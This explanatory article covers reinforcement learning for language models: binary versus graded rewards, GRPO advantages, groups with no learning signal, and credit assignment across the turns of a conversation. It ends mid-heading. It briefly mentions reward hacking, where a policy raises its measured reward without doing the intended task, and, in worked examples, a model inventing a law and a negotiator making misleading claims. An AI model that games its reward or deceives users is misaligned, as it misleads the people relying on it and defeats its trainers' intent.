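# Why right-or-wrong rewards fail for open-ended language tasks, and how graded rewards for each turn are obtained

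## Background: how language models are trained by reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that score a system's attempts at a task and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, after the models have learned to predict text. Its best-known successes are in mathematics and programming, where the score, or reward, is usually binary, with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

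Much of what people want from a language model, such as advice or a draft that sounds like them, has no correct final answer. A binary (right-or-wrong) reward suits this work badly for several reasons. Researchers have therefore looked for graded rewards, which can take several values or any value in a range, and for ways to assign them to individual turns of a conversation.

### Policy, turn, trajectory and reward

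Suppose a user has a job offer in a city four hours away, must answer by Friday, and wants help deciding. The user describes the offer, and the model asks what makes the choice hard. The user says the pay is better but the move feels wrong, and the model answers with a long, generic list of pros and cons. In the third exchange, the user mentions in passing that their father has been ill since spring, and the model asks who would look after him. In the fourth, the user says a brother lives nearby but the two of them barely speak, and the model suggests finding out whether the employer would accept a later start before settling anything with the brother. In the fifth, the user reports that the employer will wait three months, and the model writes a paragraph that does little more than congratulate them. In the sixth, the user decides to accept with the later start, and the model drafts the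 email.

Each of these exchanges is a turn, which consists of a message and the model's complete response to it. The prompt is all the text the model is given when it responds, so by the sixth turn the prompt contains everything both sides have written so far. The model produces its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model acts as the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible response. At the second turn of this conversation, the policy presumably gave a high probability to lists of pros and cons and a low one to questions about family. Training changes those probabilities by changing the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it.

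A trajectory is one complete conversation or attempt. The job conversation is a trajectory of six turns, while an attempt at a maths problem usually has only one. A reward is a number attached to some part of a trajectory. An outcome reward is given once, at the end, and a per-turn reward is given for a particular turn.

### What a training update does

Most of the algorithms in this area are policy-gradient methods. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, reduces their update to a product of two things:

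change in parameters ∝ (how good the response was) × (direction that makes the response more likely)

For any response the model has just produced, calculus gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make that response more likely, even if no one knows what a better response would be. The score determines the sign and size of the adjustment, so a positive score makes the response more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and a score of zero changes nothing.

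Raw rewards make poor scores, though. If every response to a prompt earns between 7 and 8 out of 10, the update pushes up the probability of all of them, and noise obscures the differences that matter. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the policy usually earns on that prompt. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better the response did than the baseline. Subtracting the baseline does not bias the update as long as the baseline depends only on the prompt. This is because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, so the baseline's effect on the update averages to zero over the responses the policy produces.

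Where the baseline comes from is largely a question of cost. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and takes the group's mean reward as the baseline. For response i with reward r_i, the advantage is

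A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group.

Suppose a model is asked for 17 + 25 and four answers are sampled: 42, 32, 42 and 41. The rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The update makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, weighting all four equally. If all four rewards had been the same, every advantage would have been zero. The answer 41 gets the same advantage as 32, although it is much closer to 42.

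If only one answer in a group of four is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so a correct answer affects training more when it is rare. A reward of 10 for a correct answer instead of 1 makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change in scale.

GRPO limits how much the policy changes in two ways. It caps how much a single update can gain from changing a response's probability, and it penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Every token in a response normally gets the same advantage. The formula doesn't require rewards to be 1 or 0, and the original experiments in *DeepSeekMath* scored answers with a learned model that gave graded values. Binary rewards became usual with GRPO later, more because of where rewards come from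 than because of the algorithm.

### From human preferences to checked answers

In textbook reinforcement learning, the environment provides the reward, such as points in a video game. Conversation has no built-in score. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described a substitute in which a person picks the better of two short segments of behaviour, and the training system fits a reward function to many such choices.

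OpenAI's researchers carried the idea over to a general-purpose assistant in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on the InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and they used the rankings to train a reward model, meaning a model trained on labels to predict a reward. It reads a prompt and a response and puts out one number. The training ties differences between those numbers to the odds of a preference:

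P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean that people should prefer each response half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. These predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change them. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and OpenAI had to set one by shifting the scale until human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

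The graded signal was also noisy. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the people whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other people with 69.6% accuracy. Both figures are well above chance, but a language model trained hard to maximise such a reward will be optimising partly for the reward model's errors.

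In maths and code, this problem can be avoided by computing the reward with an automatic check, such as a match with a known answer or a run of tests. Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Tulu 3*, named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". They replaced the reward model with a function that gave 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and applied it to roughly 30,000 prompts, which were maths problems with known answers and instructions whose constraints a program could verify. On grade-school maths, adding a reward model's scores to the check made the results worse.

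*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, using GRPO and two simple rules, one rewarding a correct answer and the other the required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. By mid-2026, verifiable rewards were the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

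Checking final answers was appealing because a program can do it at scale. The R1-Zero run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, so more than five million responses needed a mark, which is easy for a program but far too many for 40 contractors. The check is also objective, in the limited sense that the same answer always gets the same mark. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists the same two advantages over human preferences, saying that checked answers remove subjectivity and the cost of collecting data.

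Checking answers against a key is also much harder to exploit than a reward model. A reward model is a neural network that makes errors, and a policy may learn to exploit them during training. DeepSeek did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen reward hacking in large runs, where the policy raised the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. With an answer key, a response with faulty reasoning still earns the full reward if its final answer is correct.

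A verifiable reward can have more than two values, however. For example, a program can score a piece of code by counting how many tests it passes, and the definition in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* allows for this. Verifiable rewards were usually binary in practice because a maths answer is either right or wrong.

For everything else, DeepSeek went back to learned rewards, using both a judge and a reward model. A judge is a language model that is prompted to score responses and needs no special training. DeepSeek used its existing model, V3, as a judge to compare pairs of responses, four times per pair and in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It then trained a separate network, the reward model, on the resulting 66,000 pairs, and this network supplied the helpfulness scores during training. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of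 the final stage's 1,700 steps because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Most recently, the text that developers train on has grown much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts typical responses in the preference era at around 500 tokens. Reasoning models produced single responses of 30,000 tokens or more on hard competition problems. Agents, which search, run code and use other tools over many steps, now produce trajectories of 10 to 100 turns or longer. In one software-engineering set-up, trajectories averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

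The reward still mostly comes at the end. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) shows that even very small models are now trained this way, using a model of 0.8 billion parameters with a search tool. But *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) points out that an outcome reward spread evenly over a long trajectory gives useful steps the same credit as redundant or mistaken ones. Working out how much each turn contributed to the final result is called credit assignment.

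### A conversation as states, actions and rewards

This problem did not arise in the preference-era set-up. InstructGPT's training presented a prompt, scored one response and stopped. The job conversation could be used in such training only as separate responses, with nothing to connect the question about the father to the decision three turns later.

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole trajectory as a sequence of decisions. At turn k, the state s_k is the history so far. The policy picks an action a_k, which is an entire response of any length, and receives a reward R_k, which may be zero. Then the other side replies, and the longer history becomes the next state, s_(k+1).

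In a conversation, that history covers only part of the situation. The father's illness was relevant to the decision from the first message, but it only came up at turn three. Zhang therefore treats the state in multi-turn training as partly hidden from the model.

Wei and colleagues distinguish three ways of placing rewards in such a sequence. A terminal reward scores only the outcome. A delayed reward scores every turn but assigns the total at the end, while explicit per-turn rewards assign each score at its own turn. Standard GRPO treats the last two the same, because it uses one total per trajectory and gives every turn the same advantage.

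To judge a turn by what followed it, reinforcement learning uses the return, the sum of the rewards from that turn onward, with later ones counting for less:

G_k = R_k + γR_(k+1) + γ²R_(k+2) + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Only the present turn counts when γ = 0, and all later rewards count in full when γ = 1, which Lambert gives as the usual choice for language models. The same definition can be written as G_k = R_k + γG_(k+1), which lets one start at the last turn and work backwards.

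The table applies this to the job conversation, with γ = 0.9 and invented per-turn rewards. The last column shows the returns when the only reward is a 1 at the end, given because the user reached a decision.

| Turn | The model's response | Reward for the turn | Return from the turn | Return with only a final 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what makes the choice hard | 0.5 | 2.23 | 0.59 |
| 2 | Generic list of pros and cons | 0.1 | 1.93 | 0.66 |
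| 3 | Asks who would look after the father | 0.8 | 2.03 | 0.73 |
| 4 | Suggests asking about a later start | 0.7 | 1.37 | 0.81 |
| 5 | Congratulates the user | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 6 | Drafts the email | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The generic list at turn two has a higher return than the good suggestion at turn four because a return includes all later rewards, whether or not the turn helped cause them, and more rewards come after turn two. It makes more sense to compare a response with other responses at the same point in the conversation, which again requires a baseline.

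In the last column, drafting the email has the highest return and the opening question has the lowest, only because of their positions. With γ = 1, all six turns would have a return of 1. Discounting spreads a final reward over the turns according to their distance from the end, but that distance is a poor indicator of which responses helped.

### Three separate questions about a reward

People often call a reward "too sparse" or "too crude", which can refer to any of three problems. The reward may not vary among the responses that training compares, in which case every advantage is zero and the model is not updated. It may not measure quality, so that the responses it favours are not better. Or it may not show which turn mattered.

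A reward can measure quality, vary between responses, or apply to a single turn without doing all three. Rolling a die after each response would give every turn its own reward, and the rewards would vary, but they would measure nothing. A reward of 1 whenever the user reaches a decision would hardly vary if nearly every user reached one, and if it did vary, it might favour a model that hurries people. A thoughtful reader's mark of 7 out of 10 for the whole job conversation could measure quality very well and still give the list of pros and cons the same credit as the question about the father.

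Each of these problems needs its own remedy. Sampling more responses to a prompt makes their rewards more likely to differ, but it doesn't change what the rewards measure. A finer scale can distinguish a good conversation from an adequate one, but it doesn't identify the turn that made the difference. If the score for a whole conversation is wrong, dividing it among the turns makes their scores wrong too.

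## When a right-or-wrong final score gives no learning signal

A single right-or-wrong score at the end of a trajectory may be the same for every response in a group, or it may give the good and bad turns in a conversation the same credit. The first problem comes from how training samples and compares responses, and developers can fix much of it while keeping the binary reward. The second gets worse as conversations get longer, and larger samples reduce it only slowly.

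### How often a whole group gets the same score

Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt correctly, and suppose GRPO samples G answers independently. All G answers are correct with probability p^G, and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. In both cases every reward equals the group's mean, so

P(no signal) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

Strictly speaking, the formula for the advantage then divides zero by zero. Standard implementations set the result to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes.

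| Chance of a correct answer (p) | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 2.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt with p = 0.95 yields no signal as often as one with p = 0.05. Groups of eight work well on prompts that the policy gets right about half the time. On very hard or very easy prompts, most of the computation is wasted, because the model has to write all eight answers before we can tell that they got the same score.

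The average success rate can be a misleading guide to how often groups have no signal. Suppose half of the prompts have p = 0.95 and the other half p = 0.05. The average is 0.5, for which the table gives less than 1% at G = 8, but 66% of groups actually have no signal. The probability of no signal is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises ever more steeply towards both ends. By Jensen's inequality, the average of such a curve over many prompts is at least as high as its value at the average p.

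Real problem sets contain many prompts that a model almost always or almost never answers correctly. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, had attempted 64 times each. They found that 59% of groups would give no signal at G = 4, 44% at G = 8 and 17% at G = 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so assuming independent answers introduces little error here. The model had failed every attempt on 4.0% of the problems and solved 7.2% every time, so no group drawn from those attempts could contain both right and wrong answers.

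The share of groups with identical rewards also changes during training. As the model improves, more of the easy prompts produce only correct answers, while the hardest still produce only wrong ones. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) advises developers to log this share, because a reward curve can flatten when the signal runs out, even if the model could still improve. But a model can also keep learning when most steps give no signal. In one of Verma's runs, with a model of 32 billion parameters, 70% of steps showed zero reward and zero loss. Verma was about to stop the run, but the model was learning steadily from the other 30%.

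### How strong the signal from a mixed group is

A group with both right and wrong answers does give a signal, and its strength depends on the split. If k of the G answers are correct, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Each correct answer has the advantage (1 − k/G)/σ. There are k of them, and each counts for 1/G of the update, so together they have the weight (k/G)(1 − k/G)/σ. The numerator is σ², which leaves σ. The same calculation for the wrong answers gives −σ. GRPO's update for the prompt is therefore

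update = σ × (average direction that favours the correct answers − average direction that favours the wrong ones)

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. With eight answers, σ is 0 when none is correct, 0.33 when one is, 0.43 for two, 0.48 for three and 0.50 for four, then falls symmetrically as more are correct. A lone correct answer gets a large advantage of 2.65, but its group has only two-thirds of the weight of an evenly split one. Still, that one success restores much of the signal, and most of the loss comes from groups with no correct answer.

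The identity holds for binary rewards at the first update after sampling, if we ignore GRPO's two limits on how far the policy can move. It describes only one of the two factors in the update; the other depends on how much the right and wrong answers differ.

Groups without signal don't push training in the wrong direction. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group's mean without dividing by σ gives an update that is unbiased except for being scaled by a factor of (G − 1)/G. But these groups waste computation on answers that don't change the model, which matters when the number of training steps is limited.

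### An experiment with a fixed reference

In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K. Each run lasted 200 steps, with answers sampled in groups of four. In one run with the standard advantage, 69% of the 800 groups gave no learning signal. All four answers were wrong in 55% of groups and right in 14.5%. If the model had a 25% chance of solving every problem, about what it scored before training, only 32% of groups would give no signal.

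They compared the standard advantage with one that measures each answer against a fixed reference:

A = 2r − 1

A correct answer gets +1 and a wrong one gets −1, regardless of the other answers in its group. When all four answers in a group are wrong, the update makes all four less likely. The lost probability goes to other answers, some of which are correct, and on average this provably raises the chance of at least one success in a group.

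| Advantage | Accuracy at G = 4 | Accuracy at G = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (group mean) | 28.4% | 81.7% |
| Fixed reference | 73.8% | 85.8% |

The untrained model scored 25.5%, so training with the standard advantage at G = 4 had barely improved it. Doubling the group size removed most of the difference, which fits the explanation that the lost groups caused it. A third variant, which gave unanimous groups a quarter of the full advantage, also supports this explanation. It reached 45.9%, even though the researchers calculated that its average update was smaller than the standard method's, so the size of the average update can't explain the ranking.

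However, the 45-point gap probably overstates the gain in mathematical ability. Those scores come from the single answer each model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. When Nie and colleagues instead sampled answers to 200 of the test questions, the untrained model got 81.4% right, the model trained with the standard advantage got 85.3%, and the one trained with the fixed reference got 93.2%. Answer length may explain part of the discrepancy, because training cut answers off at 256 tokens while the sampled test allowed 512. The model may have learned mostly to finish within the token limit and in the expected format.

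Results with the fixed reference also varied more, ranging from 64.6% to 90.1% over seven runs at G = 4, compared with 26.5% to 30.6% for the standard advantage. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the models trained with groups of eight did slightly worse with the fixed reference (29.3%) than with the standard advantage (32.3%). The smallest model in the study, with 2 billion parameters, stayed at 17.4% with the fixed reference. If a model almost never finds a correct answer, making its wrong answers less likely mostly moves probability to other wrong answers.

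### Remedies that keep the reward binary

Developers can sample more answers to each prompt, but hard prompts need many. If each answer has a 1% chance of being right (p = 0.01), a group needs 69 answers before it is more likely than not to contain both right and wrong ones. Bay and Yearick calculate that 11 answers give 95% of the average signal of a very large group when p is 0.5, but that 69 are needed to reach 95% when p is 0.05. Using one group size for all prompts therefore produces more answers than necessary for prompts with middling p and too few for the rest.

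Another approach is to discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and sample replacements, as in DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws 12 times as many prompts as a step needs, samples 16 answers to each and keeps only groups with both right and wrong answers. This filtering happens before the compute-heavy part of the update, but after the model has written all the answers.

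*MR-IQA-2* (2026), on training a model to judge image quality, reports that 15.75% of groups had no variation in reward without resampling. Resampling brought that to zero and slightly improved the results, but it took 1.87 times as many trajectories and about 40% more training time. The researchers went back to plain GRPO because they didn't have the resources for it. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which started from the difficulties in Big-Math, resampling learned the fastest on the hardest prompts but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

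It takes less compute to avoid groups whose answers are all right or all wrong in the first place. *LEEPS* (2026) describes a method that, before the model writes anything, selects prompts likely to produce both right and wrong answers, so the selection requires no extra sampling.

None of this helps with problems the model never solves. For those, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used worked solutions from a teacher in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled up to 256 attempts per problem and chose 10 problems that the model rarely solved and 10 that were just out of reach. They trained the model on worked solutions to these 20 problems, then returned to ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the untrained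 models, averaged over five models. GRPO without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. The reward remained binary throughout, but the worked solutions gave the model new information that the reward could not.

Having many groups without signal is therefore a weak reason, on its own, to introduce graded rewards. A finer scale breaks ties, because two wrong answers can be wrong by different amounts, and Verma recommends it as the first fix. But Verma warns that it gives the model more ways to raise its score without getting more answers right. The stronger reasons for grading are that a binary check may not measure the quality of open-ended work and that a final score applies equally to every turn.

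### One score for every turn

Suppose a tenant asks for help because a landlord won't return a deposit. The reward is 1 if the tenant ends up with a letter they are willing to send, and 0 otherwise. GRPO samples two four-turn conversations that start from the same message.

| Turn | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what the lease says about the deposit | Asks what the lease says about the deposit |
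| 2 | Invents a law that entitles the tenant to three times the deposit | Asks for photos from the day the tenant moved out |
| 3 | Withdraws the claim when the tenant doubts it, and asks for photos | Works out which of the landlord's deductions the lease allows |
| 4 | Drafts a clear and polite letter | Drafts an insulting letter, which the tenant refuses to send |
| Final reward | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage of every turn | +1 | −1 |

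The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so every turn of conversation A gets an advantage of +1 and every turn of conversation B gets −1. The update makes the invented law more likely, with the same weight as the polite letter, and makes the analysis of the deductions less likely, with the same weight as the insulting letter. The request for photos becomes more likely in one conversation and less likely in the other. Only the opening question is treated correctly, because it is the same in both conversations and its two advantages cancel.

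The four turns of a conversation share one advantage, which is the credit assignment problem. This happens even though the group's rewards are as varied as they can be and provide a good signal. A larger group or a fixed reference would not change it.

Over many conversations the errors tend to cancel, as they did for the opening question. If inventing laws makes a usable letter less likely, turns that do it will occur more often in failed conversations, and their average advantage will be lower. But if the tenant ignores the invented law, it never affects the final score, and no number of conversations will reveal the harm. Suppose an invented law at turn two lowers the chance of success from 60% to 50%. Making that difference twice its standard error takes about 200 conversations with the invented law and 200 without it. If the chance falls only to 55%, it takes about 780 of each, because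 halving a turn's effect roughly quadruples the sample needed.

*RTPO* (2026) traces the noise to two sources besides the turn's own contribution, the situation that earlier turns left behind and chance in what happens afterwards. It also points out that GRPO's comparison becomes less fair as a conversation goes on. All responses to the first message share the same prompt, but by turn three, conversation A is recovering from a false claim and conversation B is discussing photos, so the group's mean is no longer a suitable baseline for either response.

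A fair comparison would need several responses to the same history at every turn. *MICA* (2026), on training models for emotional-support conversations, rejects this as impractical because each response leads to a different continuation, which then needs its own alternatives. Four alternatives at each of ten turns would produce 4^10 conversations, or more than a million.

### Why longer trajectories make this worse

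Each turn usually affects the result less in a longer conversation. If the outcome depends about equally on T turns, the effect of one turn is roughly proportional to 1/T. By the rule above, the number of conversations needed to detect that effect then grows with T², so going from 10 turns to 100 requires about a hundred times as many conversations.

The update also becomes noisier as the number of tokens grows. GRPO multiplies one term for each token by the same advantage and adds up the results. Jang (2026) explains in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* that the variance of a sum over T tokens contains T variances and T(T − 1)/2 covariances. The variance grows in proportion to T if the terms are uncorrelated, and to T² in the worst case, where they all rise and fall together. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives linear growth in the number of turns, assuming that the terms for different turns are roughly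 uncorrelated.

Jang originally blamed the growth on treating a response as many actions instead of one. With only a final reward, both approaches give exactly the same update, so dividing a trajectory into turns doesn't by itself improve credit assignment. The division reduces noise only if some rewards come before the end, because a turn's return leaves out earlier rewards, which the turn could not have influenced.

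The number of samples needed grows much faster in tasks where every step has to succeed. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task with n parts, where the policy gets each part right with probability p and receives a reward of 1 only if all are right. The update's signal-to-noise ratio falls as p^(n/2), and the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of that ratio, or (1/p)^n. For p = 0.8, going from 10 parts to 40 multiplies the number of samples by about 800. Both faults of the final score occur together here, because full successes become so rare that most groups contain only failures.

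An experiment in the same paper helps separate the two. The researchers trained a small model on synthetic maths problems that required chains of 8, 16 or 24 steps. Besides the usual reward for the final answer, they tried a graded reward. A judge counted how many of the intermediate results in a reference solution the response reached. The researchers either gave this score to the whole response or cut the response into four pieces and rewarded each piece for the progress it added.

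| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Progress, one score for the whole response | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Progress, a score for each piece | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the short problems, scoring only the final answer was enough, and scoring the pieces separately brought no benefit. At 16 steps, most of the improvement came from grading the whole response, presumably because failed attempts now differed in score. At 24 steps, a single graded score for the whole response did no better than scoring only the final answer, and only separate credit for the pieces helped. But when a judge instead marked each piece for logical consistency, the model did worse at all three lengths than with the final answer alone. The piece-by-piece scoring that helped relied on a reference solution,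 which advice and conversation rarely have.

Conversations are usually more forgiving than such chains because a later turn can repair an earlier one, as turn three did in conversation A. But repair also makes credit assignment harder, because it hides the earlier mistake from the final score. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) models this kind of information loss. In the model, each later step preserves only a fraction η of the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, so the evidence about the earlier step shrinks exponentially with its distance from the end. In an example with a production line of 50 stages and 10,000 finished items, the final test is informative about roughly the last 47 stages when η is 0.85. When η is 0.90, the limit is 72 stages, so the test covers the whole line. How far back a final score is informative therefore depends heavily on η, which nobody has measured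 for conversations.

Extra attempts at the same prompt help less than independent attempts would, because their outcomes are correlated. Emadi shows that if the correlation between attempts is ρ, any number of them is worth at most 1/ρ independent attempts, or ten when ρ is 0.1.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from total scores instead of step scores increases the data needed by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the rewards in every trajectory add up to its known total, then trains on the fitted rewards. They conclude that any practical advantage of step-by-step feedback probably comes from shortcomings of the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the final score. However, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies problems that are easy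 to learn with feedback on each step but hard to learn with feedback on the outcome alone.

These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The proof by Jia and colleagues requires the data to cover the situations and actions that the trained policy will encounter, and Emadi notes that the coverage needed grows exponentially with length in the processes he studies. Almost no two long personal conversations have the same history, so a final score can identify the good turns only if the fitted reward generalizes across similar conversations. For example, a reward fitted to one tenant's conversation that contains an invented law must also penalize invented laws in other tenants' conversations.

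## What pass-or-fail scoring loses on open-ended tasks, and when it still works

The remedies for groups without signal all depend on a response with a reward of 1 being better than one with a reward of 0. This is a safe assumption in maths. For advice, conversation and creative writing, someone first has to decide what counts as a pass, and most definitions leave out much of what people care about.

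### Why the maths check does not carry over

A program can only check a task if it can recognise the finished result. *UI-Mate* (2026), on training models to operate computer programs, states this requirement exactly. Every training task has a starting state, a reference version of the completed state and a scoring program R, which must satisfy

R(starting state) = 0 and R(completed state) = 1

Writing such tasks by hand takes a lot of work because the instruction, the set-up and the reward must be consistent about where the task begins and when it is done. A scoring program can pass this test and still be a poor check if it fits the one reference result but not the instruction. The researchers therefore test and repair their scoring programs in a separate stage.

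Nobody could specify a single correct end state for the job conversation, because the user might accept the offer, decline it or ask for more time, and any of these could be the right result.

Even a short factual question can have several right answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" and lists six correct names from the singles and doubles events. A check against any one of them would mark the other five wrong. A speech or a letter of apology has far more acceptable versions than anyone could list. Writing tasks like these are also common. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI usage figures in which writing accounts for roughly a quarter of all messages and about 40% of work-related ones.

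Open-ended responses are also judged on several qualities, which can conflict. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trains models in simulated social situations such as negotiations, where each side has a private goal. An evaluator scores how far a speaker achieved their goal, along with six other qualities, including believability, keeping secrets and maintaining the relationship. A negotiator may get a better deal by making a misleading claim, so a bad turn can contribute to a good outcome, whereas in maths a correct answer usually requires correct steps. Anyone who sets a single pass mark for a negotiation has to decide how much damage to the relationship a better price is worth, and the resulting 1 or 0 doesn't show how they decided.

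Finally, the right response may depend on who is asking and when. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, a report on training a companion chatbot, note that a warm, familiar reply may please an expressive user but seem intrusive to a guarded one. The same person may want enthusiasm in an ordinary week and calm, practical advice during a crisis. Human annotators don't fully solve this, because they tend to judge replies by their own preferences instead of the user's.

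### What a threshold throws away

Suppose a developer has a trustworthy measure of quality between 0 and 1 and turns it into a binary reward by setting a pass mark. The policy writes four replies to the same message, which score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. If the pass mark is 0.9, all four fail and the group provides no training signal, even though one reply is much better than the rest.

With the graded scores as rewards, GRPO has a training signal. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.218, so the best reply has an advantage of (0.8 − 0.45)/0.218, or about 1.61.

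| Reward | Quality 0.2 | Quality 0.4 | Quality 0.4 | Quality 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded score | −1.15 | −0.23 | −0.23 | +1.61 |
| Pass at 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass at 0.5 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Pass at 0.3 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |

Lowering the bar restores the signal but still loses some information about how the replies differ in quality. At 0.5, the update treats the worst reply the same as the two mediocre ones. At 0.3, it reinforces the mediocre replies as strongly as the good one. A single bar can only split the replies into two groups, and the most useful place to set it changes as the model improves.

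This comparison favours graded rewards because it assumes that the scores are accurate. Suppose four replies are equally good, but a slightly noisy scorer gives them 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns these scores into advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The reply that scored highest by chance is then reinforced nearly as strongly as the reply in the earlier comparison that was twice as good as its nearest rival. Pass-or-fail scoring with a threshold of 0.5 would pass all four replies and give each an advantage of zero, which is correct because they are equally good.

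### Different scores for equally good answers

Reward models make errors of this kind. Viswanathan and colleagues report how Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, scored answers to the Wimbledon question. Barbora Strýcová and Hsieh Su-wei won the women's doubles together, so their names are equally good answers, but the model gave them −1.7 and −8.2. It gave Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, which is lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer.

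They call this fault oversensitivity and separate two properties that a single accuracy figure combines. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two responses gets the higher score. Specificity is the chance that two equally good responses get the same score, ignoring differences smaller than some tolerance. On the eight names in the example, with a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25%. Standard tests of reward models mostly measure discriminative ability, and the best models reach 94% agreement with human preferences on one such test.

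A reward model can even have perfect discriminative ability and still be oversensitive. Suppose that quality comes in distinct levels, that each level adds s points to the reward, and that random errors are spread evenly between −s/2 and +s/2. A better response then always scores higher than a worse one, but two equally good responses almost never tie. If a developer ignores gaps smaller than a fraction ε of s, then for neighbouring levels

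discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

A larger tolerance ε produces more correct ties but misses more real differences. The average of the two properties is highest, at 5/6, when ε is 2/3. With only two levels, however, a threshold halfway between them makes both properties perfect.

In practice the errors also follow patterns, such as a preference for a certain style, so sampling more responses won't average them away.

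The proof requires gaps between the levels of quality, but the four replies in the earlier example may have come from a continuous range with no natural threshold. The paper's practical method therefore groups responses whose scores it can't reliably tell apart, instead of setting a single threshold. It estimates the uncertainty of each score by running the reward model repeatedly with random parts switched off. Training on the grouped rewards was never significantly worse than training on the raw ones and was often much better. But the three benchmarks test maths problems and instructions that a program can verify, so the result is good evidence for rounding off unreliable differences and weaker evidence on whether two levels are enough for advice or conversation.

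### Winning or losing against a reference reply

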